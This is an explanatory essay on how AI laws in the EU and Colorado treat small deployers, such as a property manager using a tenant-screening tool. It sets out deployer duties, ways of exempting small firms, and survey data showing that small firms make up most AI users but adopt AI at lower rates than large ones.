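# AI regulation that targets large deployers when adoption is led by small firms

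## What is an AI deployer, and how can a rule leave small ones out?

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) often divide responsibility between developers and deployers. A developer (a "provider" in EU law) builds an AI system or sells it to others. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work, for example to screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Lawmakers in the EU, Colorado and elsewhere have put duties on both. But some AI rules exempt deployers below a certain size or reduce their duties, so a small firm can use the same software as a large competitor and owe much less to the people it uses the software on.

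Suppose an ordinary property management company with 30 staff lets flats on behalf of their owners. It receives more applications than its agents can read closely, so it buys a tool that ranks applicants. According to *Tenant Application Screening*, a page from RICS, the professional body for surveyors, such tools check an applicant's stated income, job and rental history against online databases, search public records, and may also use credit scores and criminal records. They usually return a risk score or a traffic-light-style rating rather than a yes or no. A gap in someone's rental history might lead to a "medium risk" rating, and the agent then has to decide what to do about it. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Digital Denials*, some landlords in the United States see only the score or recommendation, without the eviction, criminal and credit records behind it.

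Suppose one applicant withheld rent because her last landlord refused to make repairs, and the landlord filed to evict her. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights points out in *AI Tenant Screening* (2026) that tenants in this position are regularly advised to withhold rent, because an eviction filing lets them ask a judge to order the repairs. Landlords can also file for any reason, lawful or not. A tool that counts filings but ignores their outcomes will still mark this applicant down.

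The company that sells the tool is the developer, the property manager is the deployer, and the applicant is the person affected. In MultiState's *AI Policy Defined*, a guide to US state legislation, a landlord who applies automated tenant scoring can be a deployer, and so can a bank that screens borrowers with an algorithm. The definition does not depend on size. The European Commission's *Recital 13*, a passage from the preamble to the EU's AI Act, defines a deployer as any person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity, so a self-employed letting agent would qualify. A rule leaves out small deployers only if lawmakers add a further limit to it.

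A company can be both a developer and a deployer, like a property manager that trains its own ranking model. Some US state bills used the term "integrators" for companies that build someone else's model into their own software and sell the result, though MultiState notes that no enacted law had used the term when it wrote. These companies are developers for most purposes because they sell a system to others.

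The applicant is not a party to any of these contracts, often does not know they exist, and sees only the deployer. When TechEquity asked renters which company had screened them, in *Screened Out of Housing* (2024), very few could name one, and most named their landlord or property manager instead.

Most deployer duties apply to what US lawmakers call consequential decisions. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official summary of that state's current law, applies the term to decisions on a person's access to education, work, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services. Deciding whether to rent someone a flat clearly qualifies. Under Colorado and California law, software whose output makes or shapes decisions about people is called automated decision-making technology, or ADMT.

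### What a deployer has to do

Some of the risk in a screening tool comes from its design, which a property manager can do little about, and the rest comes from how the tool is used. *Recital 93*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of another part of the AI Act's preamble, explains that deployers know the setting and the people in it, so they can notice risks that the developer did not foresee. For example, an applicant rated "medium risk" has a better chance with a customer who phones to ask for an explanation than with one who turns away everyone with that rating, even though both use the same ranking tool. The developer may never learn that its customers treat the rating differently.

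Laws differ in what they ask of deployers, but five duties recur.

The deployer must notify applicants twice. Before or during the application, it tells them that software will play a part in the decision, so they can supply context while it can still help. After a refusal, it explains in plain language what part the software played, which gives them something to contest. Many other protections depend on this duty, because hardly anyone will ask for a review of a score they don't know exists.

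An impact assessment is a written analysis of the harm a system may do and of the steps taken against it. The deployer writes it before first use and updates it when circumstances change. According to the European Commission's *Recital 96*, it should describe the process in which the system will be used, how long and how often it will be used, which groups of people are likely to be affected, and what specific harm they might suffer. It should also set out what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. For the property manager, this means asking who applies for these flats, and how the tool treats a recent immigrant with no local credit history or a tenant with a dismissed eviction case. The aim is to consider these questions before anyone loses a home because of the tool. But a firm can fill in the form without much thought, and it depends on the developer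 for much of the information.

Human review also takes two forms. One person may oversee the tool while the firm makes its decisions, and another may reconsider a refusal when the applicant asks. Either might find out that the court dismissed the eviction case. The European Commission's *Article 26*, its online text of the deployer duties in the AI Act, requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article on small and medium-sized firms from an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to assume an organisation chart is enough to prove this. Real evidence would be a named reviewer with the power to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, and a route for passing problems upwards. In a firm of 30 people, the reviewer may be the same agent who relied on the score in the first place,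 and will have little to check if the tool supplies only a score.

Monitoring means watching how the tool performs once it is in use. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 91* explains that a system's performance needs to be followed "in a real-life setting", which the developer's testing can't fully reproduce. Under the AI Act, a deployer that suspects a serious risk must tell the developer and the authorities and stop using the system. A property manager with a few hundred applicants a year probably could not detect a modest bias on its own, even if it was careful. Its reports may still be useful, because the developer can compare them with reports from other customers.

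Records include the logs the system generates and the deployer's assessments and notices. They become useful to the applicant months after the refusal, when she complains and a regulator or court has to work out what the tool produced, who looked at it and what they did next.

Besides these five, the firm has some smaller obligations, such as following the developer's instructions and checking that the data it enters is relevant to the purpose.

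### Four ways to spare a small firm

Lawmakers can ease rules for small firms in several ways, and the choice matters a good deal to the rejected applicant. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Small and Micro Business Assessments* (2019), guidance for UK government departments preparing new rules, lists eight options, with full exemption as the default. The eight fit fairly well into four groups.

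A firm with a full exemption has no duties under the rule. The property manager need not tell applicants about the tool or reconsider a refusal, and the regulator has no particular reason to know that the firm uses it. Other laws may still apply, such as a ban on housing discrimination, but an applicant who does not know about the score will struggle to use them. The Regulatory Policy Committee also lists voluntary schemes for small firms, which amount to a full exemption for any firm that does not join.

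A partial exemption lifts only some duties. A firm might skip the impact assessment, for example, but still have to give notice. A conditional exemption lifts duties for as long as the firm meets a condition, such as using the tool only as the developer intended. The condition can also be a date, as when a temporary exemption or a longer transition period lets small firms start complying later than large ones.

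Tiered duties apply to every firm but are heavier for some than for others. A small firm might register where a large one needs a full licence, or receive fewer inspections. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Small Business* (2024), guidance from the Australian government, suggests among other things broad principles backed by minimum standards. Tiers are easy to confuse with partial exemptions, which remove some duties entirely, and one statute can contain both. Where a national letting chain must write a full assessment, the property manager has a tiered duty if it answers a one-page questionnaire instead, and a partial exemption if it writes nothing.

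Lower fines and extra help leave the duties as they are and change what it costs to break them or to meet them. Help can mean money, training, templates or a telephone line. The AI Act's preamble, in the text from the Council of the European Union, asks national governments to run awareness campaigns for small developers and deployers and to answer their questions about the law. The Regulatory Policy Committee counts warnings in place of penalties as a partial exemption, which seems the wrong place for them. The duty is still in force and the applicant can still insist on it; only the price of ignoring it has fallen. (If the price falls to nothing, of course, the duty may exist mainly on paper.)

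### How to measure a firm

All of these methods need a line between small and large deployers. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) describe a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. They explain that thresholds are imperfect because most risks rise gradually while a threshold applies at a single point, and because the quantity is a proxy for what lawmakers care about, chosen partly because it can be measured.

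Headcount roughly tracks a firm's capacity to comply, because a firm with more staff is more likely to have someone who can take on the paperwork. It is the main criterion in the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 2003* (2003), which contains the EU's standard definition of small and medium-sized firms. The definition counts part-time and seasonal workers as fractions of a full-time worker and excludes apprentices. The Regulatory Policy Committee warns that headcount can mislead for franchises, the gig economy, and businesses that employ few people but have a large turnover or market share. AI probably adds to that last group, since firms use screening tools so that fewer agents can handle more applications.

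Turnover, which American agencies call receipts, measures the volume of a firm's trade and depends heavily on the industry. The European Commission declined to make turnover the only financial test because wholesalers and retailers naturally have high turnover. Turnover can also understate a firm's influence. A property manager that books only its fees as income, and not the rents that pass through its accounts, will look much smaller than its hold over the local housing market would suggest.

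Assets, or the balance sheet total, measure a firm's accumulated wealth. They are an obvious measure of size for banks but suit the property manager less well, because it may own some desks and a van while its clients own the buildings. A landlord that let the same flats with the same tool would look many times larger by this measure.

In practice, agencies combine measures. The US Small Business Administration (2018) relies mainly on receipts and employee numbers, and sometimes on financial assets. The EU definition combines headcount with a financial limit, and also depends on who owns the firm. If a large group controls the 30-person property manager, the group's staff and money count towards the total, and the firm is no longer small. A firm that crosses the line changes status only after doing so for two years running.

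A firm's employment and receipts don't show whether it can afford to comply. Bruce (2022), in *An Economic Analysis of Business Exemptions from Public Policies*, finds that the two don't necessarily move together in American industries, and that a limit on either will exempt some very profitable firms while covering larger ones that make little profit. Bruce would instead use profit per full-time worker, which may well be fairer to businesses but doesn't measure how many people a firm uses its software to judge.

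The number of people affected does track this. Suppose the property manager's 30 staff look after 4,000 flats, and a furniture maker with 300 staff uses a similar tool to hire 20 people a year. A headcount threshold between 30 and 300 would exempt the property manager and catch the furniture maker, although the property manager makes decisions about far more people. Bommasani and colleagues make a similar argument about developers. They warn against general measures of company size because some very influential AI developers employ few people. They would consider the kind of use as well as the amount, because decisions about housing or work matter more than most.

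Counting the people a tool affects is also difficult. A firm cannot know how many applicants a tool will rank until it has ranked them, so it may learn that it owed an impact assessment only after the assessment was due. The number is also hard for outsiders to check, whereas staff and turnover already appear in payrolls and accounts. If firms alone decide whether a rule covers them, many may decide that it does not. Bommasani and colleagues advise choosing a measure based on the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to shelter young companies can sensibly use headcount or revenue, and one meant to catch large-scale harm should use some measure of impact. Rules for AI deployers usually have both purposes, so no single measure fits them well.

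### What falls below the line

A size threshold assumes that small firms do little harm. Bradford (2004), who modelled how the costs and benefits of regulation change with size, offers some support for this. He takes the benefits to vary generally in proportion to the size of the firm or the transaction, though he concedes that benefits are harder to measure than costs. Kaplow (2019), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, gives two reasons why the assumption can fail. Exempt firms may cause more than their share of harm because they are exempt, and the exemption may draw harmful activity towards them. For instance, a large landlord that disliked the rules on screening tools could hand its lettings to several small managers.

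Whether to exempt small firms from a rule depends on the market, as two British decisions in the Regulatory Policy Committee's guidance show. When the government required energy suppliers to print a scannable code on household bills, it exempted small suppliers. They had so few customers that the rule kept nearly all of its benefit. When the government tightened the checks on people who run waste sites, it refused an exemption, because small operators made up a large part of the industry and their badly run sites were part of the problem. It let them keep simpler management systems instead.

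The text of an AI law doesn't show which of these two cases it resembles. If small deployers are like the small energy suppliers, the public loses almost nothing from an exemption, but if they are like the waste-site operators, the rule may look complete and still miss much of the conduct that prompted it. When many deployers fall below the threshold, what the rule misses depends on how much AI small firms use, what they use it for, and whether anyone else, especially the developer, can do for the rejected applicant what an exempt deployer does not have to do.

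## Do small firms lead the adoption of AI?

Small firms do not have the highest rate of AI adoption. In the United States, where official figures cover even the smallest employers, a firm with 250 or more staff is well over one and a half times as likely to use AI as one with fewer than five. Small firms make up the great majority of firms that use AI, but only because they far outnumber large ones.

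There are understandable reasons to think small firms lead AI adoption. Since September 2023, the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey has asked businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *Is AI Use Increasing Among Small Businesses?*, the Bureau's review of the first year of answers, found that the rate among firms with one to four employees rose from 4.6% to 5.8%. This was the second-highest rate of any size class, behind firms with 250 or more employees (5.2% to 7.8%). *AI in Business*, a report by the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms within the US government, also described small firms as having closed the gap with larger ones.

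By 2026, AI use was higher among large firms than small ones, and the gap had grown. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* found that AI use grew among firms with at least 20 employees between December 2025 and May 2026, but did not change significantly among smaller firms. At the end of that period, 37% of the largest firms used AI, compared with less than 20% of firms with four or fewer employees.

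Later figures are more favorable to small firms. The table compares the rates from early May, published by the loan-comparison company LendingTree in *Big Companies Are Racing Ahead on AI*, with those for the autumn, charted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. The autumn figures are averages of six consecutive surveys.

| Employees | AI use, early May 2026 | AI use, six-survey average to 4 October 2026 |
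|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 19.0% | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 19.5% | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 19.4% | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 21.3% | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 25.8% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 32.0% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 37.3% | 40.7% |

The smallest firms gained the most, at 4.3 percentage points. The ranking of the gains may not mean much, because it compares one survey with an average of six and neither column has a margin of error. But AI use among small firms must have grown. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a data page from a health-care consultancy, the rate for all US employers rose from 19.5% in early May to 24.6% in early October. Only 5% of firms have 50 or more staff. Even if all of those not using AI in May had started by October, the national rate would have risen by about 3.5 points, not 5.1.

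In 2024 the Census Bureau had projected that the smallest firms, at their pace of the time, would need about 15 years to reach 25%. They were nearly there two years later, although part of the rise comes from a broader survey question. (The question changed again in October 2026, when an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI". In the first two surveys with the new wording the national rate was 24.2% and then 25.0%, so businesses seem to have understood what was meant.)

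In the autumn column, firms with one to four staff are slightly ahead of those with five to nineteen. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), by Census Bureau economists and co-authors, calls this pattern J-shaped. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), by a Federal Reserve economist, similarly finds that the smallest firms use more AI than their size alone would predict. One reason may be age, since young firms tend to be small and use AI more. Allen also points out that a firm with thousands of staff has many more chances to answer yes, because the whole firm counts if one department uses AI. In a firm of two people, a yes means that at least half the staff use it, so comparing rates probably overstates large firms' use relative to small firms'.

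### Most AI-using firms are small, but most workers in such firms are not in small ones

A firm-weighted rate counts each firm once, and an employment-weighted rate counts each firm in proportion to its staff. The choice between them changes the answer because most American firms are small, but most workers are employed by large ones. In Allen's figures, firms with 1 to 49 employees are 95% of all firms and employ 26.6% of all workers, while firms with 250 or more are 0.9% of firms and employ 56.2% of workers.

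Multiplying these shares by the autumn adoption rates gives the make-up of AI-using firms. The rate for firms with 1 to 49 staff is 22.6%, the unweighted average of the rates for the four Census classes in that group. Allen also combined the classes this way.

| Employees | Share of all firms | Share of all workers | AI use | Share of AI-using firms | Share of workers in AI-using firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
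| 1–49 | 95.0% | 26.6% | 22.6% | 93.1% | 17.5% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% | 1.6% | 66.8% |

Out of every 100 American firms, about 21.4 are small and use AI (95 times 22.6%), and another 1.6 are larger and use it. Small firms are therefore 93% of the firms that use AI. Out of every 100 workers, 6.0 are in small firms that use AI and 28.2 are in larger firms that use it, so small firms have 17.5% of the workers in AI-using firms. The May rates give nearly the same results, 93% and 17%.

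Both findings would hold even if the survey had large errors. Small firms would still be the majority of AI-using firms if only 2% of them used AI. If all of them used it and adoption among larger firms stayed the same, small firms would still employ slightly less than half of the workers in AI-using firms. The 93% figure is therefore a poor measure of how keen small firms are on AI. If firms of all sizes adopted AI at the same rate, small firms would make up 95% of AI-using firms, so they are if anything slightly under-represented.

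The Census survey covers only businesses with employees. Including people who work alone, such as self-employed letting agents, would raise the small-firm share of deployers slightly further. The class of firms with 250 or more employees includes both regional builders and national banks, and Bonney and colleagues found AI use rates of 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, finance and professional services. Since the biggest firms in the class probably have both the highest rates and the most staff, the true share of workers in small AI-using firms is likely to be somewhat below 17.5%.

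A rule that exempted firms with fewer than 50 staff would therefore miss more than nine in ten AI-using firms, but would still cover the employers of more than four in five workers at AI-using firms. That may be tolerable if the rule is about how employers treat their own staff. The share of workers covered is much less informative if the rule is about tenants, borrowers or patients, because a property manager with 30 staff and 4,000 flats adds only 30 people to the last column.

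### Why one survey finds 18% and another 78%

Published estimates of AI use vary widely. Allen compares three for the end of 2025: 18% of firms used AI in the Census survey, 41% of workers in a household survey said they used generative AI for their job, and 78% of the workforce was at firms that used AI in the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta sends to executives. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use by their organisation, but more than a third of those respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. In a survey of small-business owners reported in *Small Business Owners Are More Confident in Their Own Companies* (O'Bannon, 2026), two-thirds used AI.

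Differences in samples and units of analysis seem to explain less of the 60-point gap between the Census survey and the executive survey than Allen suggests in calling them the largest factor. Bonney and colleagues calculated AI use from the same Census answers for the winter of 2025–26 and got 18% by firm and 32% when weighted by employment, so weighting accounts for 14 of the 60 points. The executive survey's heavier sampling of large firms doesn't explain the rest. If its respondents had used AI at the May Census rates for firms of their size, about 28% of them would have said yes, but 69% did, even without employment weighting.

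Question wording also explains a good deal of the difference between the surveys. The Census Bureau asks one yes-or-no question about the past two weeks. The Atlanta survey gives executives a list of seven technologies, including text generation and image processing, which helps them remember what their firms use. Until November 2025, the Census question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services". When the Bureau changed this to "any of its business functions", the national rate rose from roughly 10% to 17% within weeks. Reported use in manufacturing more than doubled, presumably because manufacturers that used chatbots to write marketing copy could now answer yes. Allen suspects that firms used to the old question may still be counting only substantial uses.

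Survey results also depend on who responds. Executives may feel some pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Respondents lower down may not know what happens elsewhere in the firm, though about one in ten answer "do not know". Staff may also be using AI without a manager's approval. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms reported using it in a business function. Allen doubts that hidden use by staff still explains much of the difference between surveys, given how many executives now report that their firms use AI. Hidden use still complicates a law that regulates deployers, because a rental agent who pastes an application into a chatbot has put it through an AI system, whether or not the agency's owner knows.

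Low response could bias the Census figures in either direction. About 10% of the businesses contacted, or some 117,000 firms, answered during the winter supplement. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, the Bureau adjusts for nonresponse by state and firm size, so the figures are not skewed if small firms as a group answer less often. The adjustment does not remove the bias that would arise if, within a size class, firms interested in AI were more likely to answer a questionnaire that asks about it.

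AI that comes inside other software is the hardest kind for surveys to count. A property manager who receives a traffic-light rating from a screening company may not know that a model produced it, and will answer that they don't use AI. Screening, scoring and ranking tools are often built into other products this way, so surveys may undercount the very uses that deployer laws target. Small firms seem especially likely to make this mistake because they buy ready-made products and seldom have anyone whose job is to know what is in them, but I know of no study that measures this.

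The surveys give different overall adoption rates but mostly similar rankings by firm size. In the Atlanta survey, too, the largest firms have the highest rate, though for large language models the smaller size classes have about the same rate.

### What firms pay for, and whom they hire

Payment records don't depend on what survey respondents know or admit. Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product that month. Benaich reports that 55.9% of businesses in Ramp's sample used AI in September 2026 by this measure, more than twice the Census rate. The sample consists of Ramp's own customers, who may well be more comfortable with software than the average business. Even among them, small businesses lag behind medium-sized and large ones, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal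 Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The article also concludes that industry matters much more than size.

JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) used bank data to track payments to more than 500 AI services by 4.6 million small businesses from 2019 to 2025. In 2025 about 12% paid for generative AI, up from 6% the year before. Firms that first bought AI in 2024 started at around $20 a month, and nearly three-quarters of the firms paying in 2025 paid for only one service. Firms with employees consistently had higher adoption rates than those without, even at similar revenue.

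The most quoted finding from this work is that 10% of the firms that first appeared in the bank's data in 2025 had paid for AI within six months, while the firms from 2019 took 77 months to reach the same share. Most of this gap exists because the older firms started years before there was much AI to buy. Counting forward from each group's starting year, every group from 2019 onwards reached 10% in or around 2025, when cheap generative tools were widely available.

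The share of firms that paid for AI in their first month of activity is better evidence. It rose from 1.6% in the 2023 group to 6.5% in the 2025 group, though most new firms still started without paying for any. The newest firms also caught up with older ones on the share that had ever paid for AI, even though older firms had had more years to start. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, found that older firms used AI less and larger firms used it more. New firms may therefore be ahead of older firms of the same size, but this evidence doesn't show that they are ahead of large companies.

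Both sets of payment data miss free tools and AI built into other products, and firms that rely on a free chatbot are more likely to be small. The true gap in adoption between large and small firms could therefore be narrower than the gap in payments.

Job adverts are the measure most skewed towards large firms. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the recruitment site, found that 1% of firms placed almost 90% of the American job postings that mentioned AI in 2025. Half of the very largest recruiters had posted at least one such job, compared with 1.3% of the smallest third. But a firm can subscribe to an AI screening tool without hiring an AI specialist, so these figures help identify firms that build AI or reorganise around it, but are little help in identifying those that only use it.

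### Europe

The gap by size is at least as wide in Europe. Across the EU, 20% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 8.1% in 2023, according to Gruppo TIM's summary of Eurostat figures, *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (2026), written for the association of European chambers of commerce, Colajanni found that small and medium-sized firms trailed large ones in adopting AI in every country she studied.

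Some national adoption rates for 2026 are already well above the EU average for 2025. In Germany, the share of firms using AI rose from 26% to 37% in a year, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). In Finland it rose by 17 points to 55%, and Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) puts the rate at 83% for enterprises with at least 100 staff. Latvia's rate is lower, at 18.5%, but its breakdown by firm size is the clearest. The country's statistics office, Centrālā statistikas pārvalde, reports in *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026) that 15.3% of small firms, 28.8% of medium-sized firms and 62.9% of large firms used AI. A large Latvian firm is about four times as likely as a small one to use AI, a much wider gap than in the United States.

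The EU and German figures start at ten employees, so they leave out the shops, surgeries and letting agencies that a size threshold would be most likely to exempt. In the American data, adoption is higher among firms with one to four staff than among slightly larger firms. The same may be true in Europe, but these figures could not show it.

### Use in decisions about people

The figures so far count any use of AI. A letting agency that writes its adverts with a chatbot counts the same as one that uses AI to rank applicants, although most deployer duties would apply only to the ranking. Most use is harmless, like writing adverts. Among firms with generative AI, 85% use it for writing or editing. Firms most often use AI in sales and marketing (52% of AI-using firms) and strategy (45%), and more than half of AI-using firms use it in three business functions or fewer.

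Hiring is the consequential decision that almost every firm eventually makes, but there is little evidence on how many firms use AI for it. In LendingTree's analysis of the Census supplement, 21.6% of businesses that planned to use AI within six months expected to use it in human resources. About 22% of all firms planned to use AI in that period, so roughly 5% of American firms expected to use it in human resources. Human resources work includes drafting job adverts and answering questions about holiday pay, so the share that intended to use AI to rank or reject applicants must be lower. These figures exclude firms that use AI to screen applicants without realising it.

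LendingTree does not split the figure by firm size. It may be lower for small firms, since a firm that hires one person a year has little use for a tool that sorts thousands of applications. However, in HR Partner's *The State of AI in Small Business HR* (2026), 80% of respondents said AI tools assist them in their work. I would put very little weight on this result. HR Partner sells personnel software, and the people who answer its survey are hardly typical of small employers, most of whom have no personnel staff to ask. "Assist" could also mean almost anything.

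EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 42 per cent of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies used AI and algorithmic management, which is software that assigns, monitors or assesses work. Assessing staff can lead to a consequential decision. But the headline figure combines algorithmic management with every other sort of AI, so it cannot show how many of these companies use software to assess their workers.

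The only available rate for tenant screening covers the whole real estate industry, in which 24.4% of American businesses used AI for any purpose in May 2026. The Census Bureau's list of 15 business functions has no entry for screening customers or applicants, so a landlord who used AI to score tenants would have to report that use under something like "provision of services". The rate for lending is also too broad. In finance and insurance, 33.9% of businesses used AI, and the rate was much higher among the largest firms, but it counts a broker who uses AI for meeting notes as well as a bank that uses it for credit models.

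Clinics are a little better documented. In early October, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, three percentage points above the national rate. Kent Applied found AI roughly twice as common in outpatient care, which includes doctors' offices, as in nursing homes and other residential care. Doctors' offices are usually the smaller employers, so the kind of work seems to matter more than size here, as it did in Ramp's payment data. These figures do not distinguish tools that write up consultations from tools that help decide who gets treatment.

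In May the national AI adoption rate was 19.8%. Education (34.7%), finance, real estate and health care (21.9%) were all above it, while construction, restaurants and transport were far below. The first four industries control access to schooling, credit, housing and treatment. Because the rates count each firm once, they mostly describe small firms. This suggests that small firms that can make consequential decisions about the public are more likely than the average small firm to use AI, though the rates don't show what they use it for.

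No one knows how many small employers, landlords, lenders and clinics let software influence their decisions about people, which is the number a lawmaker would most want before setting a threshold. American firms with fewer than 50 staff outnumber larger ones by 19 to 1, so unless larger firms are at least 19 times as likely to use AI for consequential decisions, most of the deployers that do so are small. That would be a lead only in the number of deployers. Small firms trail larger ones in the rate of use and in the number of workers covered, and no survey has yet counted the applicants, tenants and patients affected by these decisions.

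## Which AI laws leave small deployers out?

Few AI laws exempt deployers for being small. California's rules on automated decisions come closest, because they apply only to businesses above the thresholds in the state's privacy act. Colorado passed the best-known exemption, for firms with fewer than 50 staff, but repealed it before it took effect. The EU's AI Act has no such exemption for deployers. When Colorado and the EU eased their AI rules in 2026, they mostly did so for deployers of every size. Some older laws that also apply to AI, especially American discrimination laws, exempt the smallest firms.

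### Colorado's exemption for firms with fewer than 50 staff

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad law on AI in consequential decisions. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required every deployer to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours someone because of age, race, disability or another protected characteristic.

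The law added three duties that would have taken considerable work. A deployer had to run a risk management programme, judged against a recognised standard. It had to complete an impact assessment for each system, repeat it every year and after any substantial change, and check annually that the system was not discriminating. It also had to publish a statement on its website about the systems it used, how it managed their risks and what data it collected.

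A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees (two half-time workers count as one) was exempt from these three duties if it met certain conditions. It had to use the system only as the developer intended, and it could not train the system on its own data. Any further learning by the system had to draw on data from other sources. If the developer had supplied an impact assessment similar to the one the law required, the deployer had to make it available to the people affected.

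The property manager with 30 staff would have qualified if it bought a ready-made ranking tool, used it to rank tenants and kept its records of past tenants out of the training data. It had to meet the conditions for as long as it used the tool, so reaching 50 staff would have ended the exemption at once, whereas the EU's general definition of a small firm allows two years. The condition about the developer's assessment covered only an assessment that the developer "has completed and provided", so if the developer provided none, the property manager apparently had nothing to pass on and kept its exemption.

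The exemption left in place the duties that an applicant could use herself. The firm still had to tell her about the tool before the decision. If it refused her, it had to give its main reasons, explain how the system contributed, and name the type and source of the data. She could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The firm also owed reasonable care, and had to tell the attorney general within 90 days if it discovered that its system had discriminated. Small firms would probably have filed few such reports, since the exemption removed the annual check in which they were most likely to discover discrimination.

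About 93% of American firms that use AI have fewer than 50 staff. If Colorado resembles the country and most small deployers met the conditions, the three heavier duties would have applied to roughly one in 14 firms that use AI. The notice and appeal duties would have applied to every deployer.

In 2025 some legislators wanted to go much further. The Colorado General Assembly's *A Bill for an Act Concerning artificial intelligence systems* would have exempted any business with either fewer than 250 employees or less than $5 million in annual revenue from the entire act. A lender with 20 staff and $500 million in revenue would therefore have had no duties to its borrowers under the act. Nationally, only 0.9% of firms have 250 or more staff. The bill would also have limited consequential decisions to employment and public safety, removing housing, credit and health care for firms of any size.

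The legislature did not adopt it. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), legislators instead postponed the start of the 2024 act from February to June 2026.

### Colorado's replacement has no size threshold

Colorado repealed its 2024 act before it was due to take effect in June 2026, so no firm ever used the 50-employee exemption. In April, the AI company xAI had sued to block the act, mainly on free-speech grounds, and the US Department of Justice had moved to join the case. Colorado's attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement until the state had finished its rules or amended the act. The legislature then passed a replacement, which the governor signed on 14 May.

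The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines a deployer as any person doing business in Colorado that uses a covered automated decision-making technology, with no size threshold. The text that the legislature passed contains no exemption for small businesses, and Alston & Bird also read it that way, although some law-firm notes report an exemption for firms with fewer than 40 employees.

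The new act drops the risk programme, the impact assessment and the website statement for everyone, along with the duty of reasonable care and the duty to report discrimination. From 1 January 2027 a deployer has to do the following:

- tell people, before the decision, that it uses ADMT, for which a prominent public notice is enough;
- explain a refusal in plain language within 30 days, including the part the tool played;
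- on request, name the tool and its developer and describe the data used, as far as the developer has supplied this information;
- tell the person how to obtain and correct inaccurate personal data;
- offer human review of the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable";
- keep records for three years.

Colorado closed the gap between small and large deployers mainly by reducing what large ones owe. A firm with 3,000 staff owes far less than it would have under the earlier rules. A firm with 30 staff owes roughly what it would have owed under the old exemption, except that it gains a duty to keep records and loses the general duty of care.

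Human review may matter more than correction for the tenant whose landlord filed to evict her after she withheld rent. The act does not let her correct a score, and the record that her landlord filed is accurate even if the court dismissed the case. A reviewer must consider relevant evidence, have the power to overturn the decision, and not default to the tool's output.

A firm's size could still affect its duties through the words "commercially reasonable". According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), the draft rules contain factors for deciding when a review is commercially reasonable. If the final factors include a firm's staff or budget, a small landlord may be able to refuse a review that a large one has to give, and the applicant would have no fixed threshold to check the refusal against.

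Two other limits in the act don't depend on firm size but may matter a good deal to small firms. Health-care providers covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are exempt from most of the duties except when they hire, and need only give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. This exemption applies to two-doctor practices as well as hospital chains. The act also excludes general chatbots if nobody markets or intends them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid such use. An agent who pastes a rental application into one of these chatbots and asks for a ranking plainly intends that use, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply, but the wording leaves room for argument. The question is most likely to come up with small firms that make do with a cheap general tool.

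### Rules, lawsuit and start date

Colorado has to adopt final rules by 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page dates the first draft to 11 August 2026. A revised draft followed on 6 October, and the page lists the public hearing for 26 October.

Business groups object to several parts of the draft rules. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) says in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the draft would make deployers name their data sources and would presume that they know which sources their suppliers used. This complaint seems fair for a property manager that receives only a traffic-light rating, because it could comply only by getting the list from the developer and has little leverage if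 the developer is slow. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations, by contrast, asked the state for stronger rules.

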